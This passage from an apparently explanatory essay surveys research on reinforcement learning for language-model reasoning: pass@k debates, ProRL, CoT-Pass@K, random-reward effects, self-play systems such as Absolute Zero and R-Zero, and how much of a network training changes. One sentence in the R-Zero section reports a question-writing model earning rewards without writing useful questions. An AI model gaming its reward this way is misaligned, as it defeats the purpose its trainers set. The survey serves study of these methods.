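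Limited sampling can also make a model lose solutions. Suppose a question has two valid methods, and the base model succeeds with the common one in 20% of its attempts and with the rare one in 0.5%. The common method will succeed at least once in 97% of groups of 16 attempts, and the rare one in 8%. Most updates therefore raise the probability of the common method and lower the probability of everything else. If the rare method is the only one that works on some other question, the model may stop solving that question.

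### Problems gained and lost

A pass@k curve shows only the net change, so Wu and colleagues counted individual problems. They sampled thousands of answers per question in most comparisons, and 256 for OLMo 2, a small Allen Institute for AI model with open training data.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
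| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of this turnover is luck. A problem that a model solves on average once in 4,096 attempts will be solved at least once in only about 63% of sets of 4,096 attempts. But luck alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses, and ProRL lost more than three problems for each one it gained. For Phi-4 and OLMo 2, the difference between gains and losses is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

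None of these four runs started from a plain base model. ProRL, for example, started from a small model already trained to imitate R1, so the model had been trained on reflective reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The results show what additional training does to such a model, not what zero RL did to DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Wu and colleagues ran one comparison from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same collection of problems for imitation and for reinforcement learning with DAPO. With 256 attempts per problem, imitation kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO increased it on two and reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than imitation with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

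ProRL is also the main evidence on the other side, because its developers at Nvidia ran it for unusually long and on many kinds of task. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the models could explore much. Some of its gains were large. On a task that asks for a colouring of a 20-point network in which linked points have different colours, ProRL scored 88% with one attempt. The starting model scored 0% with one attempt and needed 4,096 to reach 90%. On a puzzle called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, 49% to 35%.

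On AIME 2024, by contrast, the starting model did better. With 8,192 attempts, it solved 93.3% of the problems, while the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. A likely explanation is that the starting model had already been trained heavily on competition mathematics but on few puzzles of the other kinds, so it had more to learn from the puzzles. R1-Zero's training concentrated on mathematics, programming, science and logic, and its base model had already been trained on a great deal of text about the first two.

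Training for longer doesn't reliably broaden what a model can solve. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through 300 steps of DAPO, its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, it rose at first but ended lower than it started.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning is nonsense. This matters a lot on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a high score at large *k* is weak evidence that a model can solve AIME problems unless someone checks the working.

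Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. Of the AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, they could clearly judge six, and five of those had at least one answer with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was four out of six. They also point to programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible, yet the base model still overtakes the trained model when both get enough attempts.

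One of their own examples of a correct solution shows how hard this checking is. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. Qwen2.5-7B's base model first got a negative number, noticed that this was impossible, and started again. Another attempt led to a contradiction. It then reached the right answer, 73, by a sound method but with two arithmetic errors that cancelled. It added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The example is still good evidence that base models can reflect and change course.

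In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the answer and the chain of thought to be correct. They applied it to DAPO-32B and its base model, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

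The advantage was less clear on MATH and AMC 2023, where the base model could often find a sound solution within a few tries. There was no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this benchmark was too different from the training problems, since it includes many physics questions and free-form answers.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-weight model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate a later version of R1, to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each answer and checked some difficult cases by hand. This model could still favour the long, explicit style of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and mark down a brief solution for leaving out steps. That would exaggerate the gap but probably wouldn't account for all of it, because the researchers found many base-model answers whose reasoning was plainly wrong.

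They also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Let *α* be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, *β* the chance that unsound reasoning does (this *β* has nothing to do with the KL penalty), and *p* the share of answers with sound reasoning. In large groups, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned answer is

*(1 − p)(α − β) / σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. With *p* = 0.2, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.1, it is +1.46, and the average for unsound reasoning is −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though no one grades it. The effect shrinks as guessing gets easier, so R1-Zero's multiple-choice science questions would have taught this less well than its mathematics problems.

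The argument shows that training should make sound reasoning more common, but not that the reasoning is new, because the model must already produce some of it before training can reward it. On this point, Wen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If CoT-Pass@K is reliable, though, the base model couldn't really solve many of the AIME problems that ordinary pass@k counts as solvable.

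### Evidence of gains beyond the base model

The clearest result against Yue and colleagues comes from Mistral-Small-24B, the model whose checking and backtracking rose from nearly nothing during zero RL. Zeng and colleagues found that the trained model's pass@k on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 stayed 13 to 30 points above the base model's at every *k* up to 128. The trained model's accuracy with one attempt eventually exceeded the base model's accuracy with eight.

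Yue and colleagues' paper included four other models from the same project, but not this one. The curves might still cross beyond 128 attempts, as some of theirs did. But the difference between base models makes sense, because the larger Qwen2.5 models already checked their work before training, so training had less to add than it did for Mistral.

A model can also learn to solve new problems by combining steps it already knows. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@1,024 will be about 0.1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the 20-step problem 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

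This is a serious objection to treating greater reliability as a lesser kind of progress. It applies well to R1-Zero, whose answers ran to thousands of tokens and whose largest gains were on the hardest MATH problems. But if training can only increase the reliability of steps the model sometimes gets right, improvement will stop once all those steps are reliable, and any problem that needs a step the model never takes will remain unsolved.

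Cai and colleagues tried to move that limit directly. In their June 2026 experiments on five models, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems a model could barely solve or not solve at all. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the original model to imitate the solutions, trained it further with GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle twice more.

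Averaged over the five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

A few dozen examples is very little, which suggests that a small amount of well-chosen help can let a model solve problems that reinforcement learning alone would miss. But the examples came from a teacher, which R1-Zero's method lacked, so the experiment doesn't show what that method could do. Wu and colleagues found that imitation alone can also widen the range of problems a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues give no results for a model trained only by imitation.

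Their starting scores raise a further doubt, because three of the five models scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. One of these, the distilled DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge competition mathematics, scored only 16.7% with 256 attempts. A score that low probably reflects the testing set-up, such as a length limit that cut off its answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit. The paper also gives two scores, 46.1% and 63.9%, for one trained model's first attempts on MATH, although its pass@256 figures for that model agree.

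### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, then even bad rewards might sometimes help. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Rulin Shao and colleagues in which Qwen models improved at mathematics when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers.

A random reward can't teach a model mathematics. If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, so the rewards contain no information about which is better. Any lasting improvement has to come from the model's existing tendencies and from the way the training formula handles noise.

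Clipping is one way random rewards can raise accuracy. Suppose GRPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one at 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, because that would require a probability of 108%. Random rewards can therefore push it up without being clipped, while the lower limit blocks some of the pushes down. A token with a probability of 10% can reach both limits, at 12% and 8%. Over many updates, this favours what the model already does most often, which raises accuracy if its usual approach is a good one.

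Qwen models are especially likely to benefit because they are sensitive to format and had memorised test problems, so a gain from random rewards on older tests is weak evidence of better reasoning. Models with open training data, such as the OLMo family, are better suited to separating these effects because researchers can search the data for the test problems.

The finding is a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen, which supply much of the evidence on both sides of this dispute. It applies less easily to R1-Zero, because DeepSeek-V3-Base was close to a pure base model and 10,400 steps of correct rewards gave the model far more to learn than a change of format.

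### Selection can add up

Training can add an ability by selecting among existing behaviors, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. The random starting network gave every legal game some probability, including games that would beat AlphaGo Lee, so by the loosest standard its later skill was already in the starting distribution. But no one could have found a winning game by sampling from that network, even with billions of attempts. The skill came from many rounds of selection, each starting from what the previous round had produced.

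The useful test is whether a trained model solves problems that its base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero passes easily. Most of the measured gains for small language models on competition mathematics fail this test, because the base models reach the same answers within about 1,000 attempts. The CoT-Pass@K results weaken that conclusion for AIME, and Mistral-Small-24B and the network-colouring puzzles are probably real exceptions. The 2026 curriculum study doesn't change the conclusion, because a teacher supplied some of the solutions.

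R1-Zero was a much larger model and trained for more than 20 times as many steps as the longest run in Yue and colleagues' table, so it may have gone further than the models listed there. Most likely, it mainly became reliable at steps its base model could already take, which let it complete long solutions the base model would almost never have finished. That would be a real gain in ability, but not what DeepSeek hoped for when it wrote of routes that no person would take. The best-known passage from R1-Zero shows it stopping to redo some algebra, whereas AlphaGo Zero played a corner variation that professionals had not known.

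## Could a language model start with less human data?

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, but R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would fail on an untrained network because the network would almost certainly never receive a reward.

With DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, an untrained network's chance of writing one particular 20-token answer is about 10⁻¹⁰².

That figure is a little unfair, since the checking program checks only the final result. Suppose a correct result takes five tokens, including the box around it, and can appear anywhere in an answer of 32,768 tokens. The chance of producing it is then about 10⁻²¹ per answer. Across the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's run, the chance of even one correct answer would be about 1 in 200 trillion. The format reward would hardly help, because the network would also have to produce the thinking tags by chance. DeepSeek-V3-Base,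 by contrast, could solve enough problems to earn rewards from the start.

Pretraining also starts from random weights, but the text supplies the correct next token, so the network doesn't have to find it by luck. Learning which of 128,000 equally likely tokens comes next provides about 17 bits of information, and an untrained network gets this kind of correction at every position. R1-Zero got a bit or two for an answer of several thousand tokens.

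### Why self-play can begin with random moves

Every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play badly. But AlphaGo Zero also needed an opponent of its own strength. If the untrained program had played only against AlphaGo Lee, it would have lost every game and learned as little as a randomly initialized language model would from olympiad problems.

Self-play kept the odds even throughout training. A game with even odds gives one bit of information. A question that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts gives only about 0.01 bits per attempt, and one that it solves 99% of the time gives about 0.08. Self-play therefore works as an automatic curriculum that gets harder as the learner improves, unlike R1-Zero's fixed set of questions.

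A small experiment in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) shows the same problem outside language. The researchers trained four agents in a gridworld, a simple environment of squares. Two agents had pretraining and two did not, and one agent in each pair could take special actions that stood in for thinking. Rewards were so rare that neither agent without pretraining learned the task. Pretraining helped even the agent that couldn't "think", which surprised the researchers.

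### How much of a start is enough?

Some pretrained models are also too weak to benefit from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek failed to improve models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights on AIME, then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion. All three larger models improved substantially, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

These results don't establish a minimum size. The largest model uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token, not many more than the 32-billion-weight model, which uses all of them. The SimpleRL-Zoo project improved a model with half a billion weights, though not enough for it to do well on AIME. A model needs to succeed occasionally on its training questions, which is more likely if it is larger or has been trained on more mathematical text.

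Even when a model is strong enough to learn by exploration, imitating a stronger model can work better. After DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, the model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The same base model did much better on every test when DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1 instead.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data to find out how much prior exposure reinforcement learning needs. They used small models with 100 million weights and had a program generate arithmetic word problems. The program could vary the number of operations separately from the setting, such as a zoo or a school. It also supplied the correct steps, so the researchers counted an answer as correct only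 if every step was right. This excluded the lucky answers that make pass@k hard to interpret.

In the first experiment, the models learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the models became more accurate on the first attempt, but their pass@128 never improved. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. The largest reported gain was 42%. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well, because the models almost never solved them.

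This fits the results from larger models. Reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems those models could solve, and it did so more for the unfamiliar puzzles in ProRL than for competition mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues then made one setting rare. The pretraining data included problems of every length in a common setting, but only two-operation problems in the rare one. Reinforcement learning used both settings equally. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1% they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. These simple examples were enough because the models could combine them with longer chains of reasoning learned elsewhere.

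The minimum in this experiment is between 0.1% and 1%, but there is little reason to expect the same percentage in R1-Zero. One percent of the experiment's 10 billion tokens is 100 million, while one percent of DeepSeek's pretraining text is 148 billion. A large model may need a much smaller share. Mistral-Small-24B learned to check its work even though it did so in nearly 0% of its answers at first.

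The study also tested mid-training, in which the model first learns to predict worked solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning a small share of the computation produced the best first attempts on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but the hardest problems required a much larger share.

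### Letting the model write its own problems

People wrote most of R1-Zero's questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, replaced such questions with programming tasks that the model wrote for itself. The model proposes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. This can become three kinds of task:

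- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict 7.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces 7.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing them. The reward for proposing a task is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise one minus the success rate. Proposing a task that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. As the model improves, it has to write harder programs to earn the same reward, so it gets a curriculum much like that of self-play in Go.

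This table gives the average of each model's programming and mathematics scores:

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-weight Coder model beat every zero RL model of similar size they compared it with, including those trained on human problems. But many of those models started from a different base model. Starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored about 46.8, compared with 46.3 for SimpleRL-Zoo, which used 8,500 human problems, and 48.6 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000. So the model's own problems were about as useful as human ones.

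A lot of human input remained. The researchers chose the three kinds of task, wrote the prompts, supplied Python and provided one seed program, which returns its input, though they say the base model could have started without it. Most importantly, the model had learned to program from human code. Llama gained the least, and it gained more from SimpleRL-Zoo's human-written problems than from those it generated itself.

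*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar method to train a model to search for information. It needs no human-written training questions or answers, but it still depends on a pretrained model and an external search system.

### Removing the answer key

Python can check a program's output, but many questions can't be checked this way, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses majority voting. It starts with two copies of a base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and the Solver is trained on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers match that answer.

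The Challenger earns the most when half of the Solver's answers agree with the majority:

*r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|*

Here *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. A penalty for similar questions keeps the Challenger from repeating itself.

This method's weakness is that the majority can be wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of the Solver's answers are 12, four are 15 and one is 20. R-Zero would keep the question, record 12 as correct and train the Solver to repeat the mistake.

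Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round against answers from GPT-4o:

| Round | First-round Solver's accuracy on the new questions | Majority answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |

The questions became harder, as intended, but the answer key became less reliable. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, and a second check with Google's Gemini estimated that only 49% of the third-round answer key was correct.

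After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average across seven mathematics tests had risen by about seven points. It scored 79.6% on MATH, close to the 80.8% it reached after training on human-labelled problems, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 10.3% to 9.6%. The model got worse in the fourth round. Smaller models declined sooner, and one with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round.

Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. The smallest model started getting worse when about 71% of its answer key was correct, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect model collapse, where a model trained on its own output loses variety and reinforces its biases. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites another explanation for stalled self-play, in which the question writer finds ways to earn rewards without writing useful questions.

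R-Zero also used a human idea of a good problem. Its prompt describes the Challenger as an expert at setting competition mathematics and calls for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The model can follow these instructions only because it was trained on text about competitions and students.

Later projects tried to prevent the decline. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) added a few human examples to R-Zero's loop to guide the Challenger. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) added a third model, the Judge, which scores answers and trains alongside the other two. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. For example, it learns to prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. It also learns to prefer an answer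 assembled from smaller solved tasks to one written in a single attempt.

J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and *G-Zero* (2026), another self-play system for open-ended tasks, declined after two. J-Zero's ten rounds are encouraging, but it started with trained models. Its Challenger and Solver were Qwen3 base models, and its Judge was an existing model trained to score answers.

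Some methods train a model on questions without the answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several rewards that don't need answers, including majority votes, measures of the model's confidence and random numbers. None of these adds information about which answer is right, so they work best for a model whose most common answer is usually correct.

### Using reinforcement learning on ordinary text

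A different approach keeps the human text but changes how the model learns from it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong et al., 2025), the model reasons before it predicts the next token. If a passage says that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the model might stop before "180", work out what comes next, and earn a reward for predicting it correctly. Dong and colleagues found that this made next-token predictions more accurate and gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

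This removes the need for labelled answers, because almost any text can supply the answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applies reinforcement learning to pretraining text. But neither method reduces the model's dependence on what people have written.

It would also be a slow way to train an untrained network. Guessing one token is far easier than guessing a complete answer, but only about one in 8,000 groups of 16 random guesses would include the right token, which ordinary pretraining supplies every time.

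### Replacing the text itself

Researchers have also tried training language models on computer-generated patterns. In a cellular automaton, every cell on a grid follows the same rule for changing according to its neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used small random neural networks as the rules and trained a language model to predict how the grids would change. The model then learned ordinary language faster. The long-term aim is to pretrain entirely on artificial data and use a small, carefully chosen collection of text to teach meaning.

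Later tests suggest that aim is distant. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the benefit in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, where training on automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. When they changed how they set the network's random starting weights, both versions improved, but the one without automata improved more, which closed the gap.

They also compared the methods at equal computation, adding computer code and artificial patterns such as sequences of matching brackets. Starting with such data never beat spending all the computation on natural language, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them many times. Artificial data helped when it came with extra computation and the model had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. The models also forgot much of what they had learned from the artificial data once they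 began learning language.

The results don't rule out narrower benefits. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that data from simple algorithms can teach particular skills that ordinary text teaches poorly, and that the benefits last through later training. The experiments used such data both to supplement text and to replace it.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), is the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's blank start. They trained two networks from random weights, without any human text. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the learner predicts the programs' output one byte at a time.

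The design avoids the problem of never earning a reward, because every string the generator can write is a valid program and every program produces output, much as every game of Go produces a winner. The generator's reward can take many values, not just right or wrong, and measures how strongly the output would push the learner's weights in the direction they have been moving. The researchers first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random bytes are always hard to predict and the learner can't learn anything from them.

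The learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, music and speech with more computation, although it had trained on none of them. It could also reverse strings and add numbers after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while none of 164 million randomly chosen programs produced it. Progress was much slower when the learner trained on random programs without the self-play curriculum.

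These models are still very small, with fewer than 25 million weights, and predicting bytes of English better falls far short of being able to answer a question. People also shaped the system by designing the programming language, trying several reward formulas and using natural data to choose the training settings. An artificial grammar that people designed to resemble the structure of language gave better predictions of text and code.

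Cowsik and colleagues then trained their learner on natural data. It learned faster than a network with random weights, but its lead had narrowed considerably by the end. They didn't count the computation used for self-play, so this doesn't contradict Stern and colleagues' finding that natural text is the better use of a fixed amount of computation.

### How far could this go?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for relying less on human data in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that useful human data is running out and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. In their view, future systems should learn mostly by acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable results such as a person's heart rate or an exam score. They also doubt that human language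 is the best medium for thought. Silver later left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues this kind of learning.

Zhao and colleagues add that a system better than any person at solving human-written problems may eventually learn little from them. Experiments so far give this idea only modest support. Models can write useful problems for themselves, but none of these systems has shown the kind of lead over human-taught ones that AlphaGo Zero had in Go.

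Silver and Sutton's own main example began with human knowledge. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, first learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This was possible because a proof checker could judge each new proof without a person's help.

Language models could probably start with much less text than R1-Zero did. Stern and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from about 100 million words or fewer. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Children also learn by seeing and touching things and by talking with people, so the comparison doesn't show that 100 million words would be enough for a machine.

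But self-play inside a computer can't replace all human data. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as repetition and recursion, from facts about a particular world, and accept that their method can't supply the facts. The rules of Go determine which moves win, but "triangle" means a shape with three sides only by convention among English speakers. A system has to learn that convention from them, either by reading what they write or by interacting with them directly.

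## Which human priors survived, and which wore away?

R1-Zero's base model learned from human text that a triangle has three sides. It also learned to write "we" in proofs, stay in one language, and leave failed attempts out of its solutions. Reinforcement learning then ran for 10,400 steps and rewarded only correct answers and proper tags. Those rewards are much more relevant to some of these priors than to others.

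### Useful, neutral and costly priors

Suppose that 20% of the model's answers to a question include a check of the result. These answers are right 60% of the time, and the rest are right 40% of the time. GRPO then gives the checked answers an average advantage of about +0.32, so checking becomes more common. The formula that Wen and colleagues used for sound reasoning works for any habit. If a share *q* of the answers has the habit, the average advantage of those answers in a large group is

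*(1 − q)(s₁ − s₀) / σ*

Here *s₁* and *s₀* are the success rates with and without the habit, and *σ* is again the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign depends only on whether answers with the habit succeed more often:

| Prior | Likely examples | Average advantage | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Mathematical knowledge, standard notation, checking | Positive | It stays or becomes more common |
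| Neutral | Tone, pronouns, values, perhaps choice of language | About zero | It stays at first but may drift |
| Costly | Showing only a short, tidy solution | Negative | It fades |

Some priors, such as standard notation, are hard to classify. The final answer must use standard notation because a program compares it with a reference, but a private shorthand in the working would earn the same reward.

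The habit of writing short, tidy solutions is the best candidate for a human prior that hurt performance. R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH questions were eight times as long as its base model's, although the training formula may explain part of that growth. In the Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, training also weakened the two habits that didn't help with the game.

The table presents a hypothesis that follows from the training formula. DeepSeek didn't report success rates with and without each habit, so the hypothesis needs testing against less direct evidence.

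### Inertia and drift

A neutral prior can last because no reward pushes against it. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If two answers *y₁* and *y₂* earn the same reward, both get the same factor, and so

*π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)*

Suppose a base model writes nine correct solutions in English for every one in Chinese. The ideal trained model would almost never be wrong, but it would keep the same nine-to-one ratio. It would also keep the mix of tones and pronouns in the base model's correct solutions.

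Real training is noisier. If a group of 16 answers has 8 in English and 8 that mix two languages, and each answer has a 50% chance of being right, the two styles get equal numbers of correct answers only about 20% of the time. Otherwise, one style gets more correct answers by chance, and training pushes the model toward that style.

Most of these pushes cancel out. R1-Zero trained on 332,800 groups, counting repeats. If each group gave one push of the same size in a random direction, the result would typically be a net of about 580 pushes in one direction. A habit that helped in every group would get 332,800 pushes in the same direction. Drift should therefore be far slower than selection, but nothing pulls a drifting habit back to where it started.

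The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the model from drifting, and each time DeepSeek replaced the reference model, the new reference included any drift up to that point.

Clipping might have helped preserve the model's existing habits, because under random rewards it can favour whatever the model already does most often, but this effect was probably small. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a clip setting *ε* of 10 for R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which means that clipping stops raising an answer's probability only after an elevenfold increase. If R1-Zero used the same setting, clipping rarely affected its training.

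A neutral habit can also spread because it tends to occur alongside a useful one. If a model writes in Chinese mostly when it uses a method from a Chinese olympiad, and the method works, training will make Chinese more common too. The formula above doesn't distinguish a habit that causes success from one that merely accompanies it.

### How much of the network changes

Comparing the weights before and after training is one way to judge how much of the base model survived. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that 86.0% of DeepSeek-V3-Base's weights were unchanged in R1-Zero, while about 94 billion had changed. In the models the paper examined, supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

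They also took two smaller models, identified the weights that reinforcement learning had changed, and repeated the training with all the others frozen. Each retrained model was nearly identical to the one from the first run, and one scored slightly higher on 500 MATH problems, 72.2% to 69.8%. The unchanged weights evidently contributed little to what the models learned.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that such counts understate how much the weights change. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, and a change of less than half that is lost in rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for the small changes to register, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

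Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A weight near 0.001 can move to the next value bfloat16 can store and still count as unchanged, so the true share of unchanged weights in R1-Zero is probably below 86%.

With a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6% and 18.8%. R1-Zero was not among their models, but two pairs of results are useful for comparison:

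| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long GRPO run on mixed tasks (ProRL) | 38.4% |

The contrast between the two methods holds, although the exact percentages depend on the test. The long ProRL run also changed more weights than the mathematics run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports the same trend within single runs, with updates reaching more weights as training continued. R1-Zero was trained for a long time, so short experiments may understate how much it changed.

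Training data and rewards determine what the model learns, but the pretrained base model also partly determines which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same small model but used different data and algorithms. In one weight matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they rotated the starting weights without changing the model's behaviour, the extra overlap disappeared.

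### Thirteen numbers

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because one piece of information can shift many weights at once. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) instead measured learning by limiting how many numbers training could adjust. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found the main directions in each of its weight matrices, and trained a few numbers that controlled fixed, random combinations of those directions. The same numbers applied throughout the network, so changing one could move many weights.

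These are the scores on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems:

| Adjustable numbers | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, too few to hold arithmetic or a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had both.

The result is less striking than it looks. The model had already been through instruction tuning, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. In another comparison, they also list an untrained score of 88.2%, taken from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. Much of the rise from 76% may therefore come from giving answers in the expected form.

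Harder problems needed more adjustable numbers. Training 392 of them raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 26.7%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 40.0%. Nobody knows how few would have been enough for R1-Zero, but Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller updates to get most of the benefit.

Their explanation, if right, also implies that SFT overwrites neutral priors while reinforcement learning mostly leaves them alone. In SFT, the model learns from a worked answer with no indication of which features matter, so it has to copy the tone and layout along with the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several new answers to each problem, and only the features that go with success are reinforced consistently. The effects of everything else tend to cancel out.

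### What a model forgets

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested that idea by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. The models were then tested on unrelated skills, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. These skills barely changed as the GRPO models improved at the new task, but they declined with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

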